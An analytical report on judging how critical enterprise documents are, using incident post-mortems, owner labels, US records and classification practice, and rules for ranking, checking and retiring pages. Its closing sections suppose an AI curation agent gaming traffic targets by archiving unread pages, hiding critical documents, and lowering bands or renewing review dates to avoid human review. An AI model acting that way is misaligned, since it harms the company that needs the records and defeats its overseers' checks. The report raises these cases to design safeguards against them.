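Models tend to do worse when they have to infer something the report doesn't contain. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models that had to predict causes from incident reports often made up plausible ones. One model correctly identified the failed file uploads but attributed them to a generic "backend service, API, or database" when the cause was a change to a load balancer's settings. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to code which work tasks were involved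 in news stories about AI incidents. The model's codes mostly agreed with those of two researchers (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it similarly tended to add plausible tasks from the wrong industry.

A model coding GitLab's post-mortem might likewise record that engineers couldn't find the restore runbook, because that often happens in an outage. Norbury could require the model to copy the sentence that supports each code, and to leave the code blank if no sentence supports it. A person could then check the copied sentences quickly.

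Models can also write runbooks from past incidents. Unnikrishnan and colleagues' system can include a command only if an engineer typed exactly that command in an incident's discussion, but the command may not suit the next failure. Only 11 of 26 engineers rated the resulting guides positively for factual accuracy, and six did for completeness.

### Rare incidents and incomplete reports

Even a very large company has little data on its worst failures. Shetty and colleagues matched roughly 4,800 guides to incidents, but only 30 of those guides were linked to an outage of the highest severity. Norbury might have one such outage in ten years, so the score it gives a document could depend entirely on that outage.

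A danger that hasn't yet occurred gives a score of zero. Suppose Norbury has had no reportable data breach in the eight years since the GDPR took effect. If such breaches happen once in five years on average, there is a 20% chance of eight years without one, so Norbury's record is weak evidence that it is safe. It would be better to combine its record with the rate at similar companies:

estimated rate = (w × r₀ + n) / (w + T)

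Here r₀ is the yearly breach rate at similar companies, n is the number of breaches Norbury has had in T years, and w is the weight given to r₀, measured in years of Norbury's own experience. With r₀ = 0.2, w = 10, n = 0 and T = 8, the estimate is 0.11 breaches a year, or about one every nine years. The breach procedure is then worth about £2,800 a year, whereas a score based only on Norbury's own post-mortems would be zero. The choice of w is a judgment, and companies that publish their breach rates may not resemble Norbury.

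A post-mortem can also leave documents out, because its author may list only technical causes or stop at blaming a person. An engineer who expects blame has a reason not to mention that she never looked for the runbook. *Weathering the Unexpected* advises organisations to focus on fixing the error rather than reprimanding people. GitLab decided to remove engineers' names from future public accounts, although the engineer in this case had no objection to being named. Norbury could use its post-mortem template to ask which documents people looked for, whether they found them, and how long the search took.

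Even when a post-mortem identifies a problem, the repair may come late or never. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) examined 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. About 30% of the proposed actions had no link to a task or a code change, so it is hard to check whether anyone did them. Staff had completed 73% of the linked tasks. The median task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 for other work, and a quarter took more than 447 days. Staff did not close more urgent tasks any faster.

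Earlier research that Pope and Sillito review suggests some reasons: nobody owns the action, people lack time, and serious incidents are too rare to create urgency. Rare incidents can also drop out of the score. If Norbury counted only the last five years of post-mortems, the runbook's score would fall to zero five years after the latest database failure, even if the database and the danger were unchanged. Norbury should keep counting a failure until it replaces the system that failed.

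## Estimating criticality from owners' declarations

Post-mortems cover only failures that have already happened. The engineer who maintains Norbury's restore runbook may know of others that could happen, and an owner declaration puts that knowledge on record. It is a statement by the responsible person or team that a document is critical, verified or must be kept. An owner can declare five things:

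| Declaration | Meaning | Restore runbook | Design record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | How much the company would lose without it | High | Moderate |
| Verification date | When someone last checked that it was correct | Three years ago | Seven years ago |
| Expiry date | When someone must check it again | In six months | None |
| Minimum retention period | How long the company must keep it | Until a year after Norbury retires the database | As long as the billing system runs |
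| Ban on automatic archiving | Only a person may archive it | Yes | Yes |

Owners should make these statements separately, because the answers vary between documents. The holiday calendar needs a check every year, but Norbury has little reason to keep old copies. The design record explains a past decision, so it needs no expiry date, but Norbury should keep the record for as long as the company uses the billing system.

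### Quality scores, keep-labels and document headers

One kind of declaration is the quality value, from 0 to 1, that companies can give a document in Google Cloud Search. Google suggests boosting documents that HR has written about benefits, and defines quality as accuracy and usefulness. Because one value covers both, a 0.5 could describe the restore runbook, which is extremely useful but may be wrong, or a perfectly correct page about something trivial.

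Companies can also define their own numeric property and let it affect ranking. Norbury could use this property to store each document's loss band as 1, 2 or 3, and keep the verification date in another field. It can also set how long a type of document counts as up to date. A setting of 100 years cancels the penalty for age, which would suit design records. These settings do not remove the separate boost for frequently clicked items.

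Labels are a simpler way to stop automatic archiving. In a reply to Avinoam's announcement of Confluence's inactivity rules, Aron Gombas of Midori, which makes an archiving app, described rules that skip any page with a "no-archive" label. Other rules archive a page on a date set for it or for a page above it. The app can give a page the status "To archive soon" for some days before archiving it, so that somebody can intervene.

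A keep-label works only if the archiving rule reads it correctly. In *Automated rule for identifying inactive pages isn't excluding labeled pages*, Confluence user erica_bogosian (2025) tested a rule that was supposed to skip pages labelled "auto-exempt". The rule still listed the labelled test page because it used the wrong variable name for labels, and the audit log showed no error. Correcting the name fixed the first part of the rule, but a second part, which sent an email report, still included the page. Norbury should test any archiving rule on a few labelled pages before letting it archive anything.

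Labels can also protect pages by accident. Atlassian's *Non-view events (moves, label updates, others) prevent Confluence Automation from detecting pages* describes a now-fixed bug in which adding a label through automation could count as activity. A script that labelled old pages "check for deletion" could therefore have kept them off the list of inactive pages.

Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, puts declarations in each document's header, where an AI agent can read them before deciding whether to open the rest. Wu's example is a runbook for production incidents. Its header records that an AI agent generated the file on 14 August 2026, that the platform team verified it the next day, and that it counts as stale after 14 February 2027. The header has no field for importance, so an agent could learn that the runbook was out of date but not how much the company would lose without it.

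Wu tested the design on 200 customer-support questions. It scored 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.767 reported for a similar system, but the two tests used different models and prompts. Wu didn't test the verification and expiry dates separately, so the result doesn't show whether agents use them well.

### The US essential-records programme

US federal agencies have a legal duty to identify the records they would need in an emergency. The regulation is Part 1223 of Title 36 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Managing Vital Records* (2009) gives its current text, which defines two classes:

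- Emergency operating records are those an agency needs to keep working during an emergency or to restart afterwards. They include emergency plans, staffing assignments and orders of succession.
- Legal and financial rights records protect the rights of the government and of the people its work affects. They include payroll, retirement and insurance records.

Norbury's restore runbook would fall into the first class and its payroll records into the second. Neither definition mentions how often anyone reads a record. The design record is a harder case, but a checklist from the Maryland State Archives (2010) would at least get it considered, because it lists specifications and development records as candidates.

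The *Essential Records Guide* (2018), published by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which oversees federal records, explains how to choose essential records. An agency's programme managers do most of the selection. They start from the functions that the agency must continue in an emergency and look for the records that support each one. They also check the agency's legal duties and existing emergency plans. The agency appoints an Essential Records Manager in writing to direct the inventory. Starting from functions makes it harder for a manager to list a favourite document that supports nothing important.

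Agencies then have several duties:

| Duty | What agencies must do |
| --- | --- |
| Copying | Copying is optional, but agencies must keep any copies far enough away to escape the same disaster |
| Access | Write retrieval instructions that people unfamiliar with the records can follow, and make emergency operating records available within 12 hours |
| Updating | Replace obsolete copies at regular intervals, which can range from daily to yearly |
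| Review | Check every year that the records are current, protected and accessible, and test the plans for recovering them |
| Destruction | Destroy originals only under an approved retention schedule, though they may destroy spare copies once these are obsolete |

A 1973 fire in St Louis shows why copies matter. It destroyed 16 to 18 million military personnel files, and NARA had no duplicates, microfilm or index. Norbury would need faster access than the federal limit, because its dispatch team can manage only four hours without the orders database. The engineer would also need a way to open the runbook if the wiki were down. FEMA (2020), the federal emergency agency, asks for retrieval instructions that cover records in cloud applications.

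In NARA's *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report*, 87% of agencies said they had identified the essential records of all their programmes, but only 65% said they reviewed the inventory every year or two. These figures are self-reported, and when NARA checked the agencies that claimed approval for a particular email retention schedule, it found that 47% of them were wrong. Answers to some other questions were about 90% accurate. The survey also doesn't measure whether staff could find and use the right record in an emergency.

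### Retention schedules

A retention schedule lists types of records and how long an organisation must keep each. A 2008 copy of NARA's schedule for its own records had 19 chapters arranged by function, such as budget, facilities and audits. Under such a schedule, the organisation keeps a tax record for the required period even if nobody opens it, and the record's owner doesn't have to remember to protect it.

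Retention periods depend on the type of record and on legal duties, so they can be a poor guide to criticality. If Norbury's schedule set a seven-year period for project papers, the design record would be due for destruction this year, although the billing system is still running. Norbury could avoid this by starting the seven years when it retires the system.

Schedules also set when organisations should get rid of records. According to NARA's annual report, 46% of agencies searching for material for information requests or lawsuits found records they should already have disposed of, and they still had to produce them. A minimum retention period therefore needs a review when it ends, or organisations will gradually end up keeping everything.

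### How often classification labels are wrong

Owners have good reason to mark too many documents as critical. An owner may get the blame if someone deletes a page that turns out to matter, while the harm from an unnecessary label falls on everyone who searches.

The US classification system has a similar imbalance. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. These labels measure confidentiality rather than criticality, but they are also broad bands based on someone's estimate of a loss.

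Auditors have tried several times to count the mistakes. GAO's *Classified Information* gives figures for 1992. For GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), auditors examined 111 recent documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* describes an official audit of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives, and its *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* covers a review by the Defense Department's inspector general.

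| Documents | Wrong or doubtful classification | Errors in markings or procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified documents, 1992 | 12.5% questionable, and up to 3% unwarranted | Included in the 3% |
| Withdrawn records at the National Archives | 24% clearly inappropriate, 12% questionable | No figure |
| Five defence offices | 26% questionable | 84% |
| Inspector general's review | No figure | 70% |

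The errors in the last column include missing dates and sources, so an error doesn't mean that a document should have been public. The reviewers doubted the judgement behind roughly 12% to 36% of the labels. In 2004, a senior defence official testified that 50% of the department's information might be overclassified, counting information marked Top Secret when Secret would have been enough.

None of these figures is a reliable rate for the whole system, because GAO did not choose its 111 documents at random and the withdrawn records were a special group. But the findings suggest that many labels can be wrong even when the law defines them and staff receive training.

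Incorrect classification is still a problem. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) describes an October Pentagon memo in which Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports the rollout of a new system in November.

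### Departed owners, old reasons and self-promotion

A declaration also becomes less useful when its owner leaves. If 15% of Norbury's staff leave each year, the person who labelled a page has a 61% chance of still being there after three years and a 32% chance after seven. Naming a team instead of a person, as Wu's header does, helps, but a reorganisation can abolish the team.

Federal agencies have trouble keeping track even of senior officials. Many agencies decide how long to keep an email based on the position of the official who sent or received it. In NARA's survey, 45% of the agencies that used this method tracked changes in those positions by hand, for instance in a spreadsheet.

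A document can also keep its label after the reason for it has gone. American officials could once classify a document without setting a declassification date, leaving that decision to the agency that had created it. According to GAO's *Classified Information*, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, believed that officials overused this option. Its reviews found that nearly 90% of documents could have been fully or partly declassified. Much of the information may have been sensitive when it was labeled and lost its sensitivity with age. At Norbury, a runbook might keep its "critical" label after the company has replaced the database.

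Authors might also use a label to promote their own work. If the marketing team gave all its pages a quality value of 1, those pages would rise above equally good pages from other teams. If every team did the same, the values would no longer affect the ranking.

Some evidence suggests that people misuse official labels, though for other motives. US rules forbid classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, which suggests that the drafters expected people to try. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Director's Message*, about the audit of withdrawn records, says that some records remained classified only to obscure other, more sensitive matters. Staff then had to work out for themselves which labels were genuine.

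### Limiting the number of top labels

Suppose 1,600 of Norbury's 40,000 documents belong in the high band. With no limit, owners label 8,000 documents as high, including 1,520 of the 1,600. With a limit of 2,000, they include 1,400 of the 1,600.

| | No limit | Limit of 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a labelled document belongs in the high band | 19% | 70% |
| High-band documents without a label | 80 | 200 |

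The limit makes the label much more informative, but it leaves out another 120 documents that should have it. NARA similarly warns in its guide that only a relatively small number of record series in most agencies should count as essential.

Limiting how many people can create labels may be less effective. In 2004, only 1,059 defence officials could decide that new information was secret. But more than 1.8 million people with security clearances could apply an existing classification to new documents that used the same information. Over five years, these copied classifications made up more than 99% of the department's 63.8 million classification decisions.

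By fiscal 2011, the number of people across the government who could classify new information had fallen to a record low of 2,362, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Agencies also reported 43% fewer original classification decisions. These figures don't cover copied labels. Norbury should therefore limit the labels themselves, and have its wiki remove a "critical" label when someone copies a page as a template.

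### Asking for a written reason

A useful reason for labelling a page critical names an event and the resulting loss, such as "If we have to restore the orders database without these steps, the outage will last about six hours longer, at £100,000 an hour." A colleague can check that claim against old post-mortems and the dependency map, but can't check "This page is very important to our team." The reason also shows when to remove the label, because the event can't happen after Norbury retires the database.

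People may ignore the requirement to give a reason for a label unless someone enforces it. In GAO's sample of 111 documents, 42% lacked required details about the sources of their classification. Norbury's software could reject a label that has no reason, but only a person can judge whether the reason is good.

### Expiry dates and new owners

An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a label. In fiscal 2011, American officials set an expiry of ten years or less for 70% of their original classification decisions, so a large organisation can get people to choose fairly short periods. But a quarter of the documents in GAO's sample had improper declassification instructions.

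For a critical document, an expired label shouldn't lead straight to archiving. The owner may have left, and nobody else may know why the document matters. A safer process would be:

1. A month before the label expires, the software asks the owner to check the document and renew the label.
2. If the owner has left or doesn't answer, the software assigns the document to the person who now holds that job, or to the team's manager.
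3. If nobody answers, the document keeps its protection but carries an "unverified" warning.
4. A records manager goes through the unanswered cases and finds a new owner or removes the label.

At ten minutes each, reviewing 2,000 labels once a year would take 333 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time. Reviewing them every six months, as in Wu's example, would double this. Busy owners may also click "renew" without reading anything, so the form should ask what they checked.

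### Auditing a random sample

If Norbury checked a random 100 of its 2,000 top labels and found 30 unjustified, the true share would probably be between 22% and 40%. That is accurate enough to show whether inflation is a serious problem. At 15 minutes per document, the audit would take 25 hours.

The sample has to include documents from every office. In 2016, the State Department's inspector general criticised the department's count of its classification decisions because the survey had left out documents from the Secretary's office (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Leaving audits to each team may not work, since GAO found that only 8 of the 19 defence units it examined had carried out the required self-inspections.

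Auditors need to judge the reason for a label as well as the paperwork. Steven Aftergood, a critic of government secrecy, told Courthouse News in response to a Justice Department audit that the root of overclassification was mistaken judgement about what to classify rather than technical errors. An auditor at Norbury should therefore check that the owner filled in the form and also ask whether the company would really lose six hours without the runbook.

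A random audit is much worse at finding critical documents that nobody has labelled. With the limit in place, 200 such documents would be scattered among 38,000 unlabelled ones, so a sample of 100 would contain about 0.5 of them on average. Dependency maps and post-mortems are better places to look for them.

### Important documents can still be wrong

An owner who declares a document critical is estimating what the company would lose without it. The declaration is not evidence that the document is correct. Some labels confuse the two. Teltek's instructions for a Confluence archiving plugin recommend the label "noarchive" for pages that "never expire". A restore runbook needs protection from archiving, but its contents can still go out of date.

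The federal guidance on essential records became outdated despite its official importance. NARA published its guide in 1996 and didn't revise it for 22 years, by which time it contained obsolete information, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives (NARA) Releases Edition of “Essential Records Guide Update”* (2018). The regulation still incorporates the February 2008 version of a government directive on emergency planning, although NARA's 2018 guide linked to a January 2017 version.

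NARA handled an older web page, *Vital Records and Records Disaster Mitigation and Recovery* (1999), better. NARA keeps it online as a historical reference, with a notice at the top that its information is no longer accurate and a pointer to the current guide, so readers can consult it without mistaking it for current advice.

A verification date is better evidence of accuracy than an importance label, but its value falls with time. Suppose changes that would make the restore runbook dangerous to follow happen at random, once in five years on average. If the runbook was correct when someone last checked it, the chance that it has become dangerous after t years is

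P = 1 − exp(−t / 5)

In the earlier example of an obsolete runbook, the company was better off without the document once this chance exceeded 20%. Here the chance passes 20% about 13 months after the last check and reaches 45% after three years. The owner of Norbury's runbook could honestly give it the highest importance today, although following it would have a nearly even chance of doing more harm than good.

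The value of a check also depends on whether someone carried out the steps or only read them. Norbury could add a field recording this to a header like Wu's, so that an engineer during an outage knows how far to trust the runbook.

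## Combining traffic and criticality in ranking and retention

Once Norbury has estimated criticality, it has two measures for each document: how often people open it, and roughly how much the company would lose without it. It must then decide which documents to show first, which to check for errors and which to remove. These decisions need different rules, because traffic is a fairly good guide to what the next searcher wants but a poor guide to which documents contain errors or can be safely removed.

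### What to show first

Norbury can keep usage in its ranking formula but limit how much it adds. It can also give critical documents a boost that applies only in the situations that make them critical:

score = 0.6T + 0.1F + 0.1L + 0.05U + 0.2 × C × M

T, F, L and U are still the scores for text relevance, freshness, links and usage. The usage weight falls from 0.2 to 0.05, so usage can still decide between two pages titled "Expenses policy", but it can't outweigh a text score that is 0.09 higher. C is 1 for a document in the high loss band, 0.5 for one in the moderate band and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the query describes a situation in which people need the document, and 0 otherwise.

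The dependency map can supply those situations. The restore runbook inherits its band from the orders database, so M should be 1 for queries about that database failing. Searchers may use different words from those in the map, so a language model could write descriptions of the problem in advance, as Pan and colleagues did for Microsoft's troubleshooting guides.

Suppose an engineer types "orders system down", and the runbook competes with the minutes of last month's orders meeting.

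| | Restore runbook | Meeting minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text relevance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Freshness | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Links | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Usage | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Score with the original weights | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Score with the new formula | 0.59 | 0.50 |

This assumes that someone has tested the runbook recently. Until someone does, it should appear with a warning and without the boost.

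A constant boost would get in the way of ordinary searches. If Norbury allows 2,000 documents in the high band, they make up 5% of the repository. A search with 600 equally good text matches would include about 30 of them, which could fill most of the first three pages of results when the searcher only wanted the minutes. People would probably learn to scroll past them, and a ranker with a skip penalty, like SharePoint's in 2013, would then lower their rank again.

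Behnam and Wang found some support for estimating usefulness separately for each query. When they did so, the share of pairs in which a required memory outscored a non-required one rose from 66% to 78%. However, the 78% figure applies only to queries they had already tested, so it isn't evidence that a system could predict usefulness for a new query.

During a failure, an engineer may paste in an error message that matches none of the descriptions. If Norbury's incident software lists the orders database as down, the search engine can use the map to find the runbook and show it in a box above the results, whatever the engineer types. The box should disappear when the incident ends.

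Reducing the usage weight will make some everyday searches slower. Norbury's staff make about 200,000 searches a year. If each took five seconds longer on average, the company would lose 278 hours a year, or about £7,000 at £25 an hour. If the new formula raised the chance of finding the restore runbook from 20% to 80%, it would save £36,000 a year on average. But if each search took 30 seconds longer, the delay would cost about £42,000 a year, and Norbury would do better to keep the old usage weight and rely on the box. The company should measure the delay before changing the formula for everyone.

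### What to check

How often to check a document depends on how quickly it goes out of date and how much an error would cost. Suppose one check costs K and Norbury repeats it every t years. Changes that make the document wrong happen λ times a year on average, staff need the document r times a year, and using a wrong version costs W.

If checks are fairly frequent, the chance that the document is wrong rises from zero just after a check to about λt just before the next one, so it averages λt/2. The yearly cost of checks and errors is then

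K/t + r × W × λt/2

The first part falls as checks become less frequent, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

t = √(2K / (λ × r × W))

| Document | Cost of a check | Harmful changes per year | Yearly loss if always wrong | Time between checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore runbook | £2,000 | 0.2 | £300,000 | 3 months |
| Breach procedure | £300 | 0.5 | £5,000 | 6 months |
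| Design record | £300 | 0 | £1,200 | No repeat checks |

The runbook's yearly loss assumes one failure in ten years and £3 million of damage from following wrong steps. The design record describes a past decision, so it needs no repeat checks.

The formula doesn't include views. If anything, heavy traffic is a reason to check a page less often, because readers report its mistakes.

Because of the square root, a bad estimate does limited damage. If the runbook's estimated loss is ten times too high, Norbury should be testing it about every ten months instead of every three. The extra tests would cost money, but they wouldn't put the database at risk.

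### What to remove

Low traffic can put a page on a list of candidates for removal, and Atlassian's *Analytics* suggests using view counts this way, to find spaces that "could potentially be archived". The decision to remove a page should depend on other evidence:

1. If someone has verified a replacement, retire the page and link it to the replacement, however many views it gets.
2. If there is no replacement, retire the page only if every available estimate of its criticality is low.
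3. Keep a retired page in storage at least until its minimum retention period ends.
4. Let a person decide whether to delete it after that.

The last two steps follow from the asymmetric rule for deletion, since a company can undo a mistaken retirement but not a permanent deletion. A short period in a recycle bin doesn't change this much. The University of Baltimore keeps deleted sites for 93 days, according to its *SharePoint Lifecycle Management Policies*. If staff need a document once in ten years on average, they have only a 2.5% chance of needing it during those 93 days and noticing the mistake in time.

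Some tools already respond to inactivity by asking the owner whether to keep the content. Microsoft's *Manage site lifecycle policies* describes a policy that an administrator can run as a simulation, which only produces a report, before turning it on. Once active, the policy emails the owners of inactive SharePoint sites every month for three months. An owner who wants to keep a site clicks "Certify site", and the software then leaves it alone for a year. The University of Waterloo's *Inactive SharePoint sites* describes a purely informational process that never deletes or restricts anything automatically.

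Microsoft's policy excludes sites with retention policies, which protects records that the organisation must keep. But it also excludes sites without owners, where there is nobody to email and where important documents may be most at risk. Its activity signals are also broad, so a site can count as active because its group mailbox received an email, even if nobody has opened its files.

The question owners are asked also matters. Microsoft asks them to confirm that a site is still active, whereas Baltimore's policy requires them to certify that it is accurate and necessary. The owner of a restore runbook could truthfully say it was necessary but not that it was active.

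### Five documents under two rules

The comparison should include an obsolete page as well as the four documents already discussed. Suppose Norbury's old expenses policy had 3,600 views last year because many people have bookmarked it. Finance posted a new edition last week, and nobody has opened it yet.

The usage-only rule ranks documents with the original weights and archives any page that had no views in the last 180 days. It does not use criticality. The combined rule uses the new formula and the four steps for removal. In the next table, the first score in each pair is the document's and the second is its strongest rival's.

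| Document | Query | Usage-only rule | Combined rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday calendar | "bank holiday dates" | 0.87 and 0.57 | 0.72 and 0.48 |
| Restore runbook | "orders system down" | 0.39 and 0.56 | 0.59 and 0.50 |
| Breach procedure | "customer data leaked" | 0.40 and 0.53 | 0.50 and 0.47 |
| Design record | "why are invoices rounded up" | 0.42 and 0.59 | 0.52 and 0.50 |
| Old expenses policy | "expenses policy" | 0.68 and 0.64 | 0.62 and 0.64 |

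The old expenses policy is compared with its new edition, so it should rank lower. The usage-only rule gets only the calendar right, while the combined rule gets all five right. The inputs are invented, so the scores illustrate how the rules work but don't prove that one is better. The design record outscores its competitor by only 0.02, and a slightly different query could reverse that order.

| Document | Views last year | Usage-only rule | Combined rule |
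| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday calendar | 9,000 | Keep | Keep |
| Restore runbook | 4 | 14% chance of archiving at each review | Keep, and test every 3 months |
| Breach procedure | 6 | 5% chance of archiving at each review | Keep, and check every 6 months |
| Design record | 0 | Archive | Keep while the billing system runs |
| Old expenses policy | 3,600 | Keep | Retire, with a link to the new edition |

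The two rules would agree about most unread pages, which probably have low criticality.

### When the estimates of criticality disagree

A document can fall into different criticality bands depending on whether the estimate comes from dependency maps, incident reports or its owner. Averaging the estimates would be a mistake, because a missing one often means only that nobody recorded a link or that nothing has gone wrong yet.

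When deciding whether to remove a page, Norbury should use the highest of the three bands, since keeping a page by mistake is easy to undo. When ranking, it should use the middle band and count a missing estimate as "none", so that a document needs support from two estimates before it can move above other people's results.

| Document | Map | Incidents | Owner | Band for removal | Band for ranking |
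| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore runbook | High | High | High | High | High |
| Breach procedure | High | None | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Design record | Moderate | None | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 2015 floor plan | None | None | High | High | None |
| Emergency passwords | None | High | None | High | None |

The design record is in the moderate band on the map because Norbury added "changing the billing system" as a task. Only its owner has called the floor plan critical, so it stays in the repository for now but gets no ranking boost, and somebody should ask the owner why it is critical.

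Norbury should deal with the emergency passwords faster. In this example, an engineer lost two hours in a real outage because she couldn't find them, which is better evidence than a blank entry on the map. Norbury should add the missing arrow from the restore runbook to the passwords, which would raise their ranking band to high.

Two matching estimates may not be independent. For example, the engineer who labels a runbook "critical" may also have written the alert that links to it. A reviewer should check who supplied each estimate before treating their agreement as confirmation.

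### What a curation agent may do alone

A curation agent, an AI system that ranks, edits, retires or deletes documents in a repository, could apply these rules far faster than people can. It could also repeat a mistake across thousands of pages. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing Complexity*, divide the work by risk in a design for AI agents that assist with financial trading. The system regularly runs this maintenance routine on its stored knowledge:

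1. Choose a type of check.
2. Look for outdated items.
3. Look for missing links and for items to merge.
4. Recalculate its confidence in each item and the item's maturity, meaning how well established it is.
5. Carry out low-risk fixes automatically.
6. Put high-impact changes in a queue for people to review.

Confidence in an item falls with the time since it was last validated, so disuse alone doesn't lower it. When new information contradicts an item, the system marks the item as invalid and stops retrieving it.

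An item must also be mature enough before it can influence a risky action. The chance that the item is correct has to be at least

loss if wrong / (benefit if right + loss if wrong)

A correct restore runbook would save £600,000 compared with having none, and a dangerously wrong one would cost an extra £2.4 million. The runbook is therefore worth having only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct, which matches the earlier limit of a 20% chance of a dangerous error.

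The design could work against rarely needed documents because an item's maturity depends partly on how often the system has reused it, along with validation evidence, measured usefulness and human review. A restore runbook gets almost no reuse, so it would have to qualify through tests and reviews. The suggested settings also devote 15% of maintenance checks to stale items and 30% to "hubs", presumably the items with the most links, which at Norbury would include the calendar.

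The evidence for the design comes from a simulation with 7,680 tasks per system. The full system scored 0.815 for quality, compared with 0.765 for a similar system that didn't mark old items as invalid. Some of that gain came from the simulator's scoring rule, which subtracted 0.04 when the full system used outdated knowledge and 0.11 when the other one did. Borjigin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is synthetic. The reported results don't measure how well the system separates low-risk fixes from high-impact changes, and the routine doesn't define either category.

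Norbury could define them by combining the type of action with the document's band.

| Action | Low-band document | Moderate or high-band document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair a broken link | Agent | Agent, with a notice to the owner |
| Change a step, name or number | Agent, with a notice to the owner | Person |
| Merge, retire or archive | Agent, with an undo option | Person |
| Delete | Person | Person |

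Broken links are a sensible place to start. SharePoint's AI feature already finds them and suggests new destinations, although Microsoft leaves the decision to a person.

Merging removes at least one document, though it looks harmless. Behnam and Wang point out that the value of merging two memories isn't the sum of their separate values, because the memories may interact. They define the right comparison as one between the whole store before and after the merge, but propose no rule for when to merge. If the agent combined Norbury's runbook with the supplier's manual and got a step wrong, the company would lose both the original runbook and the manual that could have substituted for it.

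Small actions can also add up. If the agent archived 5,000 low-band pages in a week and 1% of them were in the wrong band, it would archive 50 documents that Norbury needed. A weekly limit on archiving would give people time to notice such mistakes. Norbury should also prevent the agent from changing bands or renewing verification dates. Otherwise it could lower a document's band and then archive the document without asking anyone.

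Reviewing 200 proposed changes a week at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. If reviewers have only five hours, they will either approve changes without reading them or leave a backlog. Sorting the proposals by criticality would at least put the important ones first.

### Targets that reward removing rare documents

Companies often judge a knowledge base by its traffic. ServiceNow's *Knowledge Management indicators* include the average number of views per article, Zendesk reports how many articles people viewed, and Aha!'s *Knowledge base analytics* tracks click-through rates. These figures can be informative, but they are risky targets for an agent that can remove pages.

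Suppose Norbury's 40,000 documents get 400,000 views a year in total, and half of them get none. If the agent archives the unread half, the results look excellent:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average views per document | 10 | 20 |
| Share of documents viewed | 50% | 100% |
| Documents in the index | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Total views haven't changed, so people aren't necessarily finding anything faster. If 1% of the archived documents were critical, the agent has also hidden 200 critical documents. Rewarding the agent for average click-through would encourage similar behaviour, because it can raise that average by hiding any document that appears in many searches but gets few clicks.

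One better measure is success on drill questions, weighted by severity. Staff write questions that people might ask in an emergency as well as ordinary ones, and check whether the search engine or assistant finds a correct, up-to-date answer. The score is

Σ (weight × success) / Σ weight

Each question is scored 1 or 0. Suppose a test has 80 low-band questions with a weight of 1, 15 moderate ones with a weight of 10, and 5 high-band ones with a weight of 100. An agent that misses two high-band questions gets 98% of the answers right but has a weighted score of only 73%, while one that misses ten low-band questions gets 90% right and has a weighted score of 99%.

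With only five high-band questions, one failure changes the weighted score by 14 points, so Norbury should write more of them than their share of daily searches suggests. The questions should describe symptoms, as a new engineer would. Norbury also has to keep them hidden from the agent and replace them regularly, because otherwise the agent could do well by preserving only the documents the test covers.

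Norbury should also count the critical pages that are past their review date. This count shows neglect before it causes a loss, provided the agent can't renew the dates itself.

A third measure is the share of retired pages that the agent shouldn't have retired. Norbury can estimate this by giving a random sample of retired pages to people who know the subject. If they find 4 mistakes among 200 pages, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 5%. Out of 5,000 retired pages, that would be 40 to 250 mistakes. At 15 minutes a page, reviewing the sample would take 50 hours. Reviewers should also check extra pages where the estimates of criticality disagreed, because a random sample would contain few of them.

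### Do AI reads count as views?

Employees increasingly get answers from AI assistants that read documents for them. Products differ in whether this counts as a view.

Guru makes a knowledge base of short "cards". When Sykes, a customer, asked on the company's forum whether AI answers count as card views, the reply was that using a card as a source for an answer doesn't count, but a user's click on the card does. Helms (2025), in *Now Assist Knowledge Article View Count*, asked the same question about ServiceNow's assistant, and two other forum members answered that a summary doesn't raise an article's view count. Helms had traditionally relied on view counts to manage articles, and asked how else to find "dead" ones.

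In *Is Genius Results Stealing View Count?*, another ServiceNow user warned that an article could supply hundreds of AI answers and still show no views, so its author might retire it. Someone suggested a separate counter for these uses. ServiceNow's *How can we track knowledge articles used to generate Now Assist answers?* confirms that the product has no ready-made report of which articles contribute most to its assistant's answers, although administrators with the right access can look through a log.

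Confluence counts some AI reads but apparently not others. Atlassian's *Content insights and analytics* says that the totals include both people and agents, and that administrators can filter for either. But Dollyk reports in *Reflect AI-powered content access (Summarize, Rovo Preview) in Page Analytics* that Confluence records no page view when a person reads an AI summary in the search results or previews a source that the Rovo assistant cited. The request to change this is still open.

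Microsoft's *SharePoint* (2026) announced that SharePoint would show how often Copilot chat cites a document, as a separate figure beside the document's ordinary views. The rollout to organisations with more than 50 Copilot licences was due to finish by the end of September 2026. The first announcement, in March (Microsoft, 2026), also covered citations by AI agents, but the September version counts only Copilot chat and leaves out custom agents and Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A document that an agent consults every day could therefore still show no citations. Microsoft's *View usage data for SharePoint pages and news* describes ordinary views as visits by users and doesn't mention AI reads.

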